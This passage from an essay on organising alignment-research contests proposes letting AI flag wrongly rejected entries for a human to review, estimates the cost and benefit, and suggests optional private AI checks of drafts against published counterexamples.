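A cautious organiser could let AI rescue entries but not reject them. After both screeners rejected an entry, a model would look for a new idea they might have missed and point to the passage containing it. A third person would spend 20 minutes on each of the 20 most promising cases, which adds about seven hours. If this recovered half of the good entries the screeners wrongly rejected, the loss in the earlier example would drop from 13 to 6.5 per cent. The organiser can measure the benefit by counting how many rescued entries win a prize.

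AI can also help entrants before the judges see their work. STOC 2026 let authors request an AI review of their paper's mathematical rigour and did not share the reviews with the committee. An alignment contest could let entrants use AI to test a draft against the published counterexamples. They could then correct simple mistakes privately, and judges would have fewer of them to read. Entrants might all revise their work to satisfy the same model, so the organiser should make the test optional and keep its results out of the ranking.
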